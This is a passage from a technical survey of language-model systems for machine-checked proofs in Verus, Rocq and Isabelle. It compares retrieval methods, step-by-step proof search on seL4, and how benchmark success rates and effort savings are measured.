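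Verus relies on the solver's answer instead of building a proof that a small kernel checks, and it has no proof state for the user to transform tactic by tactic, so it is not a proof assistant in the strict sense. A model can have trouble identifying which hints the solver needs. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a median of 24 lines of proof to tasks where people had added 9, often because it was guessing.

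KVerus gives the model three kinds of knowledge. The first comes from a dependency graph, whose nodes are the project's functions, specifications, lemmas and types. An arrow runs from one item to another if checking the first may require information about the second. Starting from the target, KVerus follows the arrows for up to three steps and puts what it finds into the prompt. This collects the definitions a statement depends on, even when their text doesn't resemble it.

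However, the graph can't find every lemma the proof will need. It links the target to the things its statement mentions, but a helpful lemma may not be linked until someone writes a proof that calls it. KVerus therefore searches for lemmas separately. Many project lemmas have no comments, so a language model first writes a plain description of each one from its formal conditions. For a new target, the model summarises what the proof will require, and KVerus looks for lemmas whose descriptions are close in meaning to that summary.

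One example comes from CortenMM, the memory-management module of the Rust operating-system kernel Asterinas. The target lemma is that every node on the path through the page table for a range of memory addresses is valid, and that the path's length is 5 minus a number called the guard level. The graph supplies the definition of a well-formed address range. The search supplies another lemma, which had no comment in the source but which KVerus had described as proving that the guard level is always between 1 and 4. The generated proof calls this lemma and several others.

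The third kind of knowledge is Verus's documentation, which KVerus consults when writing and repairing proofs. In one case, Verus reported a possible arithmetic underflow inside a loop. KVerus retrieved the page explaining that loops don't automatically inherit a function's preconditions, and the model added the missing condition to the loop invariant.

Liu and colleagues removed the proofs of 359 functions and lemmas from three multi-file projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 write them again. The baseline used the same model with up to ten rounds of feedback from Verus but none of the three kinds of knowledge. They counted a task as proved if any of three runs succeeded. They also removed each kind of knowledge in turn:

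| Project | Tasks | Baseline | KVerus | Without code context | Without lemma search | Without Verus documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathSpec-Bench (mathematics translated from Lean) | 104 | 10 | 81 | 42 | 63 | 75 |
| Memory Allocator | 89 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 2 |
| CortenMM | 166 | 5 | 52 | 10 | 7 | 22 |
| All three | 359 | 16 | 183 | 102 | 121 | 99 |

KVerus proved 51.0% of the tasks and the baseline 4.5%, but finding project premises accounts for only part of that gap. On Memory Allocator, removing the code context or the lemma search made no real difference, while removing the documentation cut the result from 50 to 2. Poor knowledge of Verus, a young language that changes often, seems to have been the model's main limitation there. Over all three projects, removing the documentation lowered the result slightly more than removing the code context did.

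CortenMM is the closest of the three to seL4, with an average of 13.9 lemmas per task, and project knowledge was essential there. KVerus lost 42 of its 52 successes without the code context and 45 without the lemma search, so at least 35 of the 52 needed both. A model that has only the definitions or only the lemmas gets little benefit from them.

The baseline was also weak. In a "hands-off" setup on VeruSAGE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 688 systems-verification tasks. The tasks were different and the model was newer, but 16 out of 359 clearly isn't the most a model can do in Verus without KVerus's knowledge base.

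KVerus still failed on 114 of the 166 CortenMM tasks. In practical use on the same module, it repeatedly failed to prove that one operation, which skips part of the page table while locking it, preserved the system's invariants. The statement wasn't true because the specification was missing two conditions. No retriever could fix that, so an engineer had to correct the specification.

### RagVerus: smaller gains and a direct test

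Zhong and Si (2025), in *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models*, used a simpler form of retrieval for Verus and got smaller gains. Their benchmark, RVBench, contains 755 tasks from four projects. In the 82 "simple" tasks, the human proof uses the project's types and notation but calls no other proof functions. In the 673 "complex" tasks, the proof also needs lemmas or other proof functions.

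RagVerus retrieves up to three solved examples with similar code. It also retrieves definitions and possible premises by comparing plain-language summaries. GPT-4o wrote two initial proofs and then made at most two repairs, both with and without retrieval. The counts below are sums of the paper's results.

| Project | Simple tasks, without → with retrieval | Complex tasks, without → with retrieval |
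|---|---|---|
| VeriSMo (a security module for virtual machines) | 7 → 23 of 52 | 52 → 52 of 331 |
| IronKV (a distributed database) | 4 → 4 of 12 | 17 → 23 of 117 |
| Vest (parsers for binary data) | 5 → 6 of 16 | 20 → 33 of 198 |
| Anvil (controllers for cloud systems) | 1 → 1 of 2 | 5 → 11 of 27 |
| All | 17 → 34 of 82 | 94 → 119 of 673 |

Zhong and Si report a relative improvement of 27%, which matches the result for VeriSMo alone. Across all four projects, successes rose 38%, from 111 to 153.

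On VeriSMo, retrieval more than tripled the successes on simple tasks but added none on complex ones. The simple tasks need no lemmas, so retrieval must have helped in another way, most likely by showing the model the project's notation and special types. Zhong and Si noticed that models without retrieval often used Rust's ordinary integers where a proof needed Verus's mathematical ones. On the complex tasks, they found that proofs often needed more premises than RagVerus returned, and that tasks with similar code could need different premises. Retrieval did improve results on complex tasks in the other three projects.

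Zhong and Si also tested perfect premise selection on IronKV's 129 tasks by replacing the retrieved dependencies with the signatures of the premises that the human proof used. The model proved 22 tasks, compared with 27 using RagVerus's own retrieval, 21 with no retrieval and 18 with randomly chosen material. Differences of about five tasks could be chance, but supplying the correct premises clearly didn't produce a large improvement. Zhong and Si think that, besides signatures, the model needs to see the related types and how people use the premises.

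### Why retrieval can help most and still not be enough

VeriSoftBench and KVerus seem to disagree because their weaker conditions had different shortcomings. In VeriSoftBench, the weaker prompt already contained the curated premises, mixed in with other material, so removing that material gained only a few points. KVerus's baseline had no help with definitions and lemmas from other files and no up-to-date guide to the language, so it had far more room to improve.

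Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose the prompt contains everything the proof needs for 10% of theorems, and the model can prove 40% of theorems when it has everything it needs but none otherwise. It would prove 4% of all theorems (0.1 × 0.4). Perfect retrieval would raise that to 40%, still leaving 60% unproved. With the original retrieval, a model that always used its premises correctly would prove only 10%. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the results of KVerus's baseline and of Gemini with curated premises.

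The two abilities also depend on each other. AutoReal's ablation showed that the right facts help much more once a model has learned how proofs in the project work.

The share of theorems that models can't prove even with the right premises should therefore shrink as models improve, and it has. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) ran newer models as coding agents on the 100 theorems from the Aristotle comparison. The agents could read the project's files, with the proofs removed, but nobody selected premises for them. They had up to eight attempts, with three runs of the Lean compiler in each. Claude Opus 5 proved 99 or 100, depending on its effort setting, Claude Fable 5 proved 96, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved 93 or 97, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had earlier proved 65.

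Dedicated search tools made little difference to these models. In OpenCode, a different agent program, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 67 theorems without Lean retrieval tools and 70 with them. The same model proved 93 in Codex at the same effort setting, which suggests that the way an agent works can matter more than whether it has a specialised retriever.

These 100 theorems are easier than the full benchmark because the same-file lemmas are visible, and few of the theorems come from the largest repositories. Nearly half come from a single project, while five come from ArkLib and none from lean-mlir. Lwin didn't test the full set of 500, so the results don't show how these agents would do on the projects where Gemini 3 Pro had the most trouble.

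## Searching step by step with the proof assistant

Even with the right premises in its prompt, a model has to choose and order the tactics. In a single pass, it does this without seeing the proof state each tactic produces. Step-by-step search shows the model that state after every tactic.

A proof state usually has several plausible next steps, so the search forms a tree. The theorem is at the root, every other node is a proof state, and each link is a tactic. Best-first search scores every unexplored state and picks the one with the highest score. The model suggests tactics for that state, the proof assistant runs them, and the search adds the resulting states to the tree. The search stops when a state has no goals left or when it reaches its search limit. If one sequence of tactics isn't working, the search can return to an earlier state and try another.

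### An early trial on a file system

In *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2025) tried a simple version of this with general-purpose models on FSCQ, a file system with a Rocq proof that it meets its specification even if the computer crashes. The model proposed up to eight tactics at each proof state, and each search could query it at most 128 times. The search dropped any tactic that caused an error, took more than five seconds, or led to a state already in the tree. The prompt contained definitions and theorem statements from the current file and its imports. In one version, it also included the human proofs of a random half of FSCQ's theorems as hints.

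GPT-4o with hints did best, proving 38% of a sample of theorems. The rate was over 57% for theorems with human proofs shorter than 64 tokens. Those make up about 60% of FSCQ, so the rate on the rest must have been roughly 10%. No model proved a theorem whose human proof was longer than 512 tokens.

Most of the failed searches stopped before reaching the request limit because the models, though they could see the proof state, had no workable suggestions left for any state in the tree. Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 128,000. But when Qin and colleagues hand-wrote prompts containing only the essential definitions, the models proved some very short theorems that they had failed to prove before.

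### How the seL4 search works

To train their models to make those suggestions, He and colleagues replayed the human proofs of 26,081 seL4 theorems in Isabelle and recorded the proof state before each step. This gave 181,887 pairs of a state and the step a person took there. They then fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, to predict the step from the state. Lin and colleagues trained the FVEL models on the same theorems, but used each finished script as a single training example instead of making one from every step.

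The prompt contains only the current proof state. He and colleagues argue that the next step depends only on what remains to be proved, and that the words in the goal help predict which tactics and lemmas will work. The model therefore doesn't see the earlier steps or a list of available lemmas, so it has to rely on lemma names learned in training.

In each round, the system picks up to five states and uses the model to generate 128 candidate steps for each. Isabelle runs them all, and the system applies two rules to try to repair the ones Isabelle rejects. If a tactic doesn't work on the goal, the system tries the step's lemmas with the 12 most common tactics in the training data. If Isabelle doesn't recognise a lemma's name, the system takes 128 facts that part of Sledgehammer selects as relevant and substitutes the most similarly spelled names, for example the top three. This can fix a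 small error in a name, but it won't help if the maintainers have renamed the lemma entirely or if the model chose the wrong lemma.

Isabelle can accept a step that turns a provable goal into an unprovable one. To prove "A or B", for instance, a tactic may replace the goal with A, which may be false. To catch such steps, the system uses two Isabelle tools, QuickCheck, which tries random values, and Nitpick, which searches for small counterexamples. If either finds a case where the goal is false, the system discards the state. It also discards duplicates, using a third tool to check whether two states follow directly from each other. For a lemma about overflow in signed machine arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicates, and counterexamples ruled out 52.3% of the remaining states, leaving about 2,250 to explore.

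The system ranks the surviving states by how likely the model thought the steps leading to them were:

score(s_L) = [log p(a₀ | s₀) + log p(a₁ | s₁) + … + log p(a_{L−1} | s_{L−1})] / L^α

Here L is the number of steps taken so far, and p(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to step aₜ in state sₜ. With the default α = 1, the score is the average log-probability per step.

The division matters because each extra step makes the sum more negative. Suppose the search reached one state in two steps with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and another in six steps with probability 0.6 each. The sums, in natural logarithms, are −2.30 and −3.06, so the shorter path would rank first even though the model gave one of its steps a probability of only 0.2. The averages are −1.15 and −0.51, which puts the longer path first. The correction used by He and colleagues comes from *BFS-Prover*, work on Lean by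 Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), who argue that researchers had neglected simple best-first search in favour of more elaborate methods.

The score measures only the model's confidence in its own steps. It doesn't count the remaining goals, which the score in PROMISE does, or estimate how hard they are.

Running Sledgehammer on every state would take too long, so the system runs it only after a search fails, on the 16 highest-scoring states, with a limit of 60 seconds. This worked for same_object_as_commute, a lemma stating that a relation between two capabilities is symmetric. The search explored seven ways of splitting the problem and selected a split by kind of capability. Sledgehammer then proved the remaining cases in seven short steps.

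### A 29-step proof of a one-line lemma

The system proved another lemma, hv_inv_ex, without Sledgehammer. The lemma concerns the function that handles memory faults on Arm processors:

{ P } handle_vm_fault t vp { True }, { P }

This Hoare triple has two postconditions, one for a normal return and one for an exit through an exception. The first, True, requires nothing. The lemma therefore means that any condition P that holds before the function runs still holds if the function exits with an exception.

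The human-written proof is one line that splits on vp, the kind of fault, and runs wpsimp with five named lemmas. Each lemma establishes that some operation, such as reading one of the processor's fault registers, leaves P unchanged.

The search found a 29-step proof that uses none of those five lemmas. The proof also begins by splitting on vp. It then runs wp and unfolds the definition of getDFSR, which reads a fault register. After another wp, a case split and some tidying, the model proposed applying the rule hoare_post_imp, which replaces a postcondition with another that implies it. The model had to supply the new postcondition, which is that P holds and the machine's state equals the second part of a pair called (aa, ba). He and colleagues report that four steps of this kind were essential to keeping the proof manageable. The proof treats two other register reads, getFAR and getIFSR,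 in much the same way.

The names aa and ba don't appear in the lemma. Isabelle probably created them when an earlier step split a result into parts, and the model could copy them from the proof state.

Much of the proof also re-establishes what the five existing lemmas already prove, because the search lacked the right premises. Engineers would have good reason to prefer the one-line human version, which is easier to read and maintain. Since the human proof is one line long, this success counts among the shortest proofs in the results by length, and it isn't evidence that the search can prove theorems that take people 29 lines.

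### Results on seL4

He and colleagues tested the system on three sets of theorems that Lin and colleagues had held out from training. Two are random samples of the project, and the third, harder set comes from three sessions absent from the training data. About 2,790 theorems remained after the team removed those that were no longer valid.

| Method | Theorems proved | Share of all theorems | Share of the harder set |
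|---|---|---|---|
| Selene's method, with GPT-4o | 156 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| Isabelle's basic automation | 164 | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| FVEL's method, with Mistral-7B | 219 | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| Sledgehammer | 1,124 | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Step-by-step search, Qwen3-1.7B | 1,965 | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| Step-by-step search, Mistral-7B | 2,167 | 77.6% | 69.8% |

The paper's figures for Mistral on the main test set don't agree. It reports a success rate of 89.0% but also 811 proved theorems, which is about 82% of the approximately 991 valid theorems that the other percentages imply. The overall rate of 77.6% fits the counts, which the calculations below use.

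Sledgehammer alone proved about five times as many theorems as either method that writes whole proofs. It selects premises from the available facts, so it doesn't need to generate lemma names from memory. For seL4, a language model that writes proofs in one pass is therefore a poor substitute for Sledgehammer, which Isabelle users already have.

The search did far better than Sledgehammer, but its success depended heavily on proof length. It proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines. By subtraction, it proved about 87% of the others. Theorems with long proofs are one-seventh of the total but account for about half of the failures.

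The models that He and colleagues fine-tuned may already have been trained on seL4's public proofs. To check for copying, the team compared the generated proofs with the human ones. Similarity was low and fell as proofs grew longer. Even among one- and two-line proofs, only 16.7% were identical to the human version. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, though the models could still have learned useful lemma names from the public proofs.

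Without further training, the Mistral system also beat Sledgehammer on three other Isabelle projects. On a model of x86 processor instructions, the subject closest to seL4, it proved 65.1% of the theorems, compared with 32.6% for Sledgehammer. The lead was much smaller on floating-point arithmetic (58.0% against 48.4%) and on verifying logic solvers (55.1% against 48.0%), where Sledgehammer is strong.

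### What each part contributes

He and colleagues also ran a general-purpose model, DeepSeek v3.2, on 200 randomly chosen theorems and added parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Theorems proved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 11 (5.5%) |
| With tree search | 25 (12.5%) |
| With tree search and retrieval | 66 (33.0%) |
| With tree search, retrieval and Sledgehammer | 104 (52.0%) |
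| Fine-tuned model with tree search and Sledgehammer | 140 (70.0%) |

Search more than doubled DeepSeek's successes but added only 14 theorems. Access to the proof state can't account for all of that gain, because search also gives the model many more tries. Lack of access to the proof state therefore explains only a small part of DeepSeek's failures. As on FSCQ, the model had the goal but often failed to pick the project lemmas and tactics that would make progress.

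Retrieval raised the number of theorems proved from 25 to 66, the largest gain in the table, although Ahn and colleagues call retrieval based on shared words shallow. He and colleagues modelled their retrieval on Rango's keyword search, but their system shows the model the individual steps that people took in similar states, along with premises chosen by Sledgehammer's relevance filter. Retrieval may have helped partly because the system, like Rango, searches again whenever the goal changes.

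These gains depend on the order in which the team added the parts. Sledgehammer added 38 theorems when it came last, but at its overall rate of 40%, it would prove about 80 of the 200 on its own. If it came first, search and retrieval together would seem to add only about 24. The table also has no version with retrieval but no search, so it can't show how much retrieval would help a model that writes the whole proof at once.

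In the last row, the fine-tuned model replaces DeepSeek and works without retrieval, yet it proved 36 more theorems. A small model trained on 181,887 seL4 steps evidently needs less help from the prompt than a large model without that training. The study didn't test the fine-tuned model with retrieval. Rango combined the two in Rocq, where retrieval raised the success rate even of a model trained to write tactics.

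Search can't make up for a model that doesn't generate useful proof steps. In a separate test without Sledgehammer, Mistral-7B with tree search proved none of the theorems before fine-tuning and 59.8% after it. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 0.1% and 57.1%.

The Mistral result also allows the closest comparison so far between writing a whole proof and searching for one. FVEL's method trains nearly the same model on the same theorems, but on complete proof scripts, and it proved 7.8%. Training on individual proof states and searching over them raised that to 59.8% without Sledgehammer. The comparison is imperfect because the search also had repair rules and could test up to 640 new steps per round. But more attempts alone would be unlikely to close the gap, since AutoReal gained only about 15 percentage points by going from five whole-proof attempts to 256, even with the right facts in its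 prompt.

The repair rules mattered most when few of the model's suggestions were valid. For 77 theorems, none of the first suggestions was valid, so without repair the search ended immediately. With repair, the system proved 24.7% of these theorems. Counterexample checking saved effort on some theorems but didn't directly raise the overall success rate.

### Why searches fail

For the 241 validation theorems that the system failed to prove, He and colleagues logged 7.77 million attempted steps, about 32,000 per theorem. Isabelle rejected 69.8% of these steps with an error.

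Of those errors, 61.1% came from names that didn't exist in the current context, nearly all of them lemma names. Another 17.9% came from well-formed tactics that didn't fit the goal. The remaining errors included syntax mistakes, wrong types and tactics that timed out.

Unknown names were also a common cause of failure for GPT-4 on Selene. In step-by-step search, such a mistake invalidates one step instead of the whole proof, but failed steps still use up the budget. About 43% of all attempted steps on these theorems failed because of an unknown name. The prompt lists no lemmas, so the model has to guess their names, and the repair rule can fix only names spelled similarly to that of a relevant fact. Listing the available premises in the prompt is an obvious remedy, and He and colleagues name better use of premises as a direction for future work.

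For the other two sets, the team recorded how deep each failed search went before its budget ran out:

| Greatest depth reached | Failed searches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 (2.4%) |
| 1–10 | 6 (1.3%) |
| 11–30 | 109 (24.2%) |
| 31–60 | 181 (40.1%) |
| More than 60 | 145 (32.0%) |

About 96% got past depth ten, whereas most failed searches on FSCQ ran out of options. The seL4 system has 128 suggestions per state instead of eight, plus a trained model and repair rules, so it nearly always has another option to try.

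He and colleagues take the depths as a sign that most failed searches made real progress and then ran out of budget, but many of the deep searches may not have been getting closer to a proof. Human proofs in this collection average about seven steps, yet 72% of the failed searches went deeper than 30. Isabelle can accept a step that rearranges the goal without making it easier, and the score doesn't discourage such steps. It averages over the path, so a long series of routine simplifications can keep a high score as long as the model is confident in each one.

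The team also points out that Sledgehammer couldn't finish any of the 241 failed validation theorems. This reveals little about how close the searches came, because any theorem Sledgehammer finished would have counted as a success.

A larger budget would help if the searches were nearly finished, but if they were making no progress toward a proof, the system would need a plan. Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) describe the lack of a plan as a general weakness of step-by-step proving, because the search follows the current state without a view of the whole proof. A person working on a long proof might decide early to establish a stronger condition halfway through and then choose each step with that in mind. The seL4 model can propose a stronger condition, as it did for hv_inv_ex, but at the next step it receives only the new goal and has to infer the condition's purpose again.

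Planning is probably only part of the problem, though. When He and colleagues supplied the first 90% of each human proof, the success rate rose only from 77.6% to 86.0%. Over three fifths of the failures remained, even though for long proofs a person had already made most of the important decisions. The result is harder to interpret for short proofs, because 90% of a one-line proof may be no help at all. But some of the searches must have failed because they didn't find the right lemma or tactic near the end.

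A few theorems may have been impossible to prove as stated. In 23 of the 241 failed validation searches, QuickCheck found a counterexample to at least one state. He and colleagues suspect that extracting these theorems from seL4 dropped an assumption. However, a counterexample partway through a search may only mean that the model took a bad step, as happened thousands of times with the overflow lemma. Only a counterexample to the original statement would show that the theorem was unprovable.

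To handle longer proofs, He and colleagues suggest having a large model plan the proof and break it into smaller goals, while small models search for the individual steps.

### What feedback costs

Step-by-step search depends on fast responses from the proof assistant. In CRefine, the session for the refinement to C, a single step can take more than a minute. At one minute per step, Isabelle would need over ten hours to check the 640 candidates in one full round one after another, and about three weeks to check the 32,000 attempts on an average failed validation theorem.

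Much of that minute apparently went on reprocessing theorems and proofs unrelated to the step. He and colleagues therefore built a new interface to Isabelle that caches this work. It can also copy and restore proof states, so trying a different tactic doesn't require replaying the proof from the beginning. These savings are essential because making 32,000 attempts in two hours means checking more than four every second. But a cache can't speed up a tactic that is slow on a large goal, which is a particular concern for proofs about C code.

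The successful proofs took 139 minutes on average, with a few very slow ones pulling up the mean. The system found 58.4% of them within ten minutes, 73.4% within half an hour and 80.8% within two hours. These times conflict with the two-hour limit that the paper says applied to every method. If the percentages refer to successful proofs, as seems likely, a strict two-hour limit would have reduced the overall success rate from 77.6% to about 63%, still well above Sledgehammer's 40.3%.

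Model calls add to the cost. A search with DeepSeek or GPT-4o cost about $4.10 per theorem, so the team used only 200 theorems in the ablation. Running all 2,790 or so would have cost over $11,000. Small models are much cheaper to run at this volume, and He and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning to generate steps faster.

That choice makes sense when Isabelle can check a step in a fraction of a second, because testing hundreds of quick guesses then takes less time than producing one careful guess. When a check takes a minute, a slower model that needs only a few tries could finish sooner. He and colleagues propose search policies that take these times into account, along with more caching and parallel checking.

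## What success rates on seL4 measure

He and colleagues report a 77.6% success rate on seL4, the highest of five published rates. The other four are for Selene, FVEL, AutoReal and PROMISE. But the five teams tested different theorems, gave their systems different help and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the rates can't be used to rank the systems. The number of theorems a system proves is also a poor guide to how much work it saves.

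### Five tests

| | Selene | FVEL | AutoReal | PROMISE | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Zhang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Ahn and colleagues | He and colleagues |
| Theorems tested | 340 | 1,929 | 660 | 223 | About 2,790 |
| How chosen | Random sample at each level of proof length | Random sample of the project, plus three separate sessions | Every theorem in ten theories, one from each category of proof | Three levels of proof length, from five parts of the project | FVEL's test and validation theorems that were still valid |
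| Human proofs | 41% are one line, none over 20 | 6.9 steps on average | Any length | 45% are one line, none over 20 | About 6.2 lines on average |
| Project material in the prompt | None | None | Facts used in the human proof | Patterns from similar proofs, and lemma names | Current proof state only |
| Attempts or time | Up to 5 attempts | 1 attempt | Up to 256 attempts | About 30 model calls | Up to 640 new steps per round, with a stated limit of two hours |
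| Counted as solved | Isabelle accepts the proof within ten minutes | Isabelle accepts the proof | Isabelle accepts any attempt | No goals remain and the whole theory builds | No goals remain |
| Best result on the full set | 27.1% | 7.9% | 51.7% | 53.8% | 77.6% |

Three teams have run Selene's method with one attempt per theorem, and their results differ widely. GPT-4 proved 20.6% of the original benchmark. Ahn and colleagues rebuilt the method with GPT-4.1, which proved 30.5% of 200 lemmas whose human proofs were at most six lines long. With GPT-4o, the method proved only 5.6% of the theorems that He and colleagues used.

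GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4, so the low score probably isn't due to a weaker model. Proof length can't fully explain it either, because about 42% of the lemmas in the FVEL collection have one-step proofs, close to Selene's share of one-line proofs. The examples in the prompt may have mattered. Selene took them from the same level as the target, so the prompt for a lemma with a one-line proof gave GPT-4 five other one-line proofs, which were a strong hint about the length of the answer.

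The help a model receives can also change its score on the same theorems. In further experiments on Selene's 139 one-line lemmas, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 extra material:

| What GPT-4 received | Proved |
|---|---|
| The basic prompt | 41.7% |
| Text from the most similar part of the seL4 proofs | 47.5% |
| The opening lines of the facts used in the human proof | 52.5% |
| Similar text, and a second try with Isabelle's error message | 61.9% |

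Having the human proof's facts in the prompt, as AutoReal did, can therefore be worth about ten percentage points on short proofs.

AutoReal's average also depends on which theories the team picked. The seL4 project lists important theories for each category of proof, and the team used the first one on each list, except in one category where the listed theories contained no theorems and the team substituted another. Two of the ten theories supply 54% of the test theorems. AutoReal proved 72.4% of the theorems in one of them and 43.4% in the other. It proved 28.3% of the 46 theorems about refinement to C. Two other categories have only one theorem each.

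Even the 77.6% depends on which theorems are counted. The 2,167 proved and 692 unsolved theorems that He and colleagues report give a rate of 75.8%. Counting all 3,044 theorems in the three sets, including those that were no longer valid, gives 71.2%.

### Theorems proved and lines covered

Suppose a project has ten lemmas, nine with one-line proofs and one with a ninety-line proof. A system that proves the nine short ones has a success rate of 90% but produces only 9.1% of the project's proof lines, and a person still has to write the other 90 lines. A system that proves only the long lemma has a success rate of 10% but produces 90.9% of the lines.

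The seL4 results show the same pattern. For each method, He et al. calculated the share of all human-written proof lines that belong to the theorems it proved. The last column below gives the average number of human-written lines per proved theorem.

| Method | Share of theorems | Share of proof lines | Average human proof, in lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene's method | 5.6% | 1.1% | 1.3 |
| Isabelle's basic automation | 5.9% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
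| FVEL's method | 7.8% | 1.6% | 1.2 |
| Sledgehammer | 40.3% | 15.0% | 2.3 |
| Step-by-step search | 77.6% | 36.2% | 2.9 |

The theorems that the search failed to prove have human proofs averaging about 17.6 lines, six times as long as those of the theorems it proved, so they account for nearly two thirds of the proof text. But the search's lead over Sledgehammer is larger when measured in lines. It proved 1.9 times as many theorems as Sledgehammer and covered 2.4 times as many lines.

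Lines of proof are only a rough measure of work. An engineer may spend a day finding a single line, while a long proof may repeat one routine argument for 20 cases. Still, counting lines is better than counting theorems, which gives a one-line proof the same weight as a ninety-line one.

### The estimated 79.8% saving

He and colleagues also estimate that their system would reduce the effort of writing proofs by 79.8%. To simulate a person and the system working together, they gave the system the first part of each human proof and let it try to finish. They started with nothing, then supplied the first 10% of the lines, the first 20%, and so on up to 90%. If the system first succeeded with a share σ of the proof, they counted the saving as 1 − σ. A theorem it never finished counted as no saving. The average is

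η = Σ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)(1 − σᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of theorems the system could finish when given a share σᵢ of the proof. Before the first term, p is zero.

The system proved 77.61% of the theorems with no help, so the first term is 77.61 × 1. Giving it 90% of the human proof instead of 80% raised the completion rate from 82.74% to 86.03%, which adds 3.29 × 0.1, or about 0.33 points. All nine terms for partial proofs add only 2.2 points, so collaboration contributes very little and the estimated saving is almost the same as the success rate.

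The formula also weights every theorem equally, regardless of length. In the ten-lemma project, suppose the system can finish the long proof once a person has written 81 of its 90 lines. The formula gives a saving of 91%, but the system saved only 18 of the 99 lines, or 18%. For seL4, the line-weighted saving would be about 42%, assuming the theorems the system could finish only with help are as long as the average theorem it couldn't prove alone.

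The simulation also supplies a correct opening, taken from a finished proof. An engineer starting a new proof may spend most of the time on openings that don't lead to a proof, and doesn't know at which line to hand over to the system. The formula leaves out this time and the time spent waiting for failed runs.

### Related lemmas in training and test

Lin and colleagues split most of their collection at random, lemma by lemma, and put about 92% of those lemmas in the training set. If a test lemma is closely related to one other lemma in this part of the collection, that other lemma is very likely to be in the training set. Closely related lemmas are common among seL4's invariant lemmas.

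Holding out whole sessions is a better test, and Lin and colleagues did this with SysInit, SysInitExamples and LibTest. They report that the lemmas in this set have a lower average import depth than those in the random test set (31 versus 74) and shorter human proofs (5.5 steps on average versus 8.1), although they describe these lemmas as deeper and harder.

He and colleagues' results suggest that these theorems are hard mainly because they're unfamiliar:

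| Method | Random validation set | Held-out sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | 40.5% | 40.9% |
| Search with Mistral-7B | 79.8% | 69.8% |
| Search with Qwen3-1.7B | 73.6% | 61.1% |

Sledgehammer, which doesn't learn from this training set, did equally well on both. The trained models lost 10 to 12.5 points, which is a rough estimate of how much they gain from having seen neighbouring lemmas. The sessions may also differ in other ways that affect a language model more than Sledgehammer. The search still has a large lead on the held-out sessions, so related lemmas in the training data can't explain most of its success.

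A base model could have been trained on the proofs in the held-out sessions before the researchers fine-tuned it, because seL4's proofs were public long before any of these models existed. To check for copying, He and colleagues compared each generated proof with the human one, measuring the edits needed to turn one into the other and the proportion of elements they share. Similarity was low and fell as proofs grew longer.

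This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model can remember the important part of a proof and write the rest differently. If the human proof is `by (simp add: foo_def)`, a model might write `apply (unfold foo_def)`, `apply clarsimp` and `done`. The two scripts share only one of their eight distinct words, though both depend on remembering `foo_def`. AutoReal's results have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues report that 93.55% of its successful proofs differ from the human versions, but a small difference in wording is enough to count as different.

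He and colleagues argue that memorised proofs would stay similar to the originals at any length. That would be true of perfect recall, but a model that remembers only fragments would also drift further from them as proofs get longer.

Theorems written after a model's training data ends would be a stronger test. Proofcraft's 2026 proofs for the real-time version of seL4 are good candidates. Proofcraft's confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm is also new, but it is probably a weaker test because confidentiality proofs for other processors already existed.

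### Goals cut out of their context

Extracting a lemma from a large project can also make it impossible to prove. Suppose a section of a theory assumes that n is greater than zero and contains the lemma that n divided by n is 1. If an extraction tool copies the lemma without the assumption, the extracted lemma is false, because Isabelle defines zero divided by zero as zero. No model can prove it, but the failure still lowers the model's benchmark score.

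Zhang and colleagues checked for such faults in Selene. They sampled 405 lemmas and isolated each in its own session, but only 360 still verified there. Causes of failure included wrong session settings and a simple parser that cut some lemmas short. They dropped the other 45, then set aside 20 as prompt examples. The check removed a fifth of the longest procedural proofs but only a tenth of the one-line proofs, which made the benchmark slightly easier. Their isolation method couldn't handle lemmas inside Isabelle's "contexts" and "locales", where shared assumptions are common, so they had already excluded those lemmas.

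Extraction faults probably have little effect on the 77.6% success rate. Even if all 23 validation theorems whose failed searches turned up counterexamples were unprovable, along with the same share of failures in the other two sets, excluding them would raise the overall rate by less than two percentage points.

### What every benchmark gives away

All five tests give the system a theorem statement that is known to be provable, but finding that statement is part of the work of verification. For example, the benchmark's theorem that cap_swap preserves valid_objs already includes the other four parts of the precondition. An engineer might first try to prove the theorem without them, and discover them only when the proof gets stuck.

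Each theorem also comes after everything its human proof needs, so an author has already chosen and proved the intermediate facts. Isabelle has these facts loaded even when the prompt doesn't list them, and a tactic such as wp can use the tagged ones automatically.

The lemmas that each theorem depends on are also already proved, whether or not the system could have proved them. In the invented project with ten items, theorem T rests on lemmas L1 to L4, and a benchmark tests T with all four in place. If a system had to prove all five itself, with a 77.6% chance at each and independent results, it would succeed 28% of the time (0.776⁵). Real failures aren't independent, and a person could fill the gaps. But a benchmark that supplies a finished library doesn't measure how one failure can block the proofs that depend on it.

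### Finishing a verification and keeping it up to date

A success rate of 77.6% across the FVEL collection's 29,125 lemmas would leave about 6,500 unproved, most of them probably among the longer ones. Isabelle lets an author skip a proof with the command `sorry` and continue as if the lemma were true. This is useful for planning, but every later theorem that uses the lemma depends on an unproved assumption and may be false if that assumption is false. The kernel's correctness proof is complete only when every lemma it relies on is proved.

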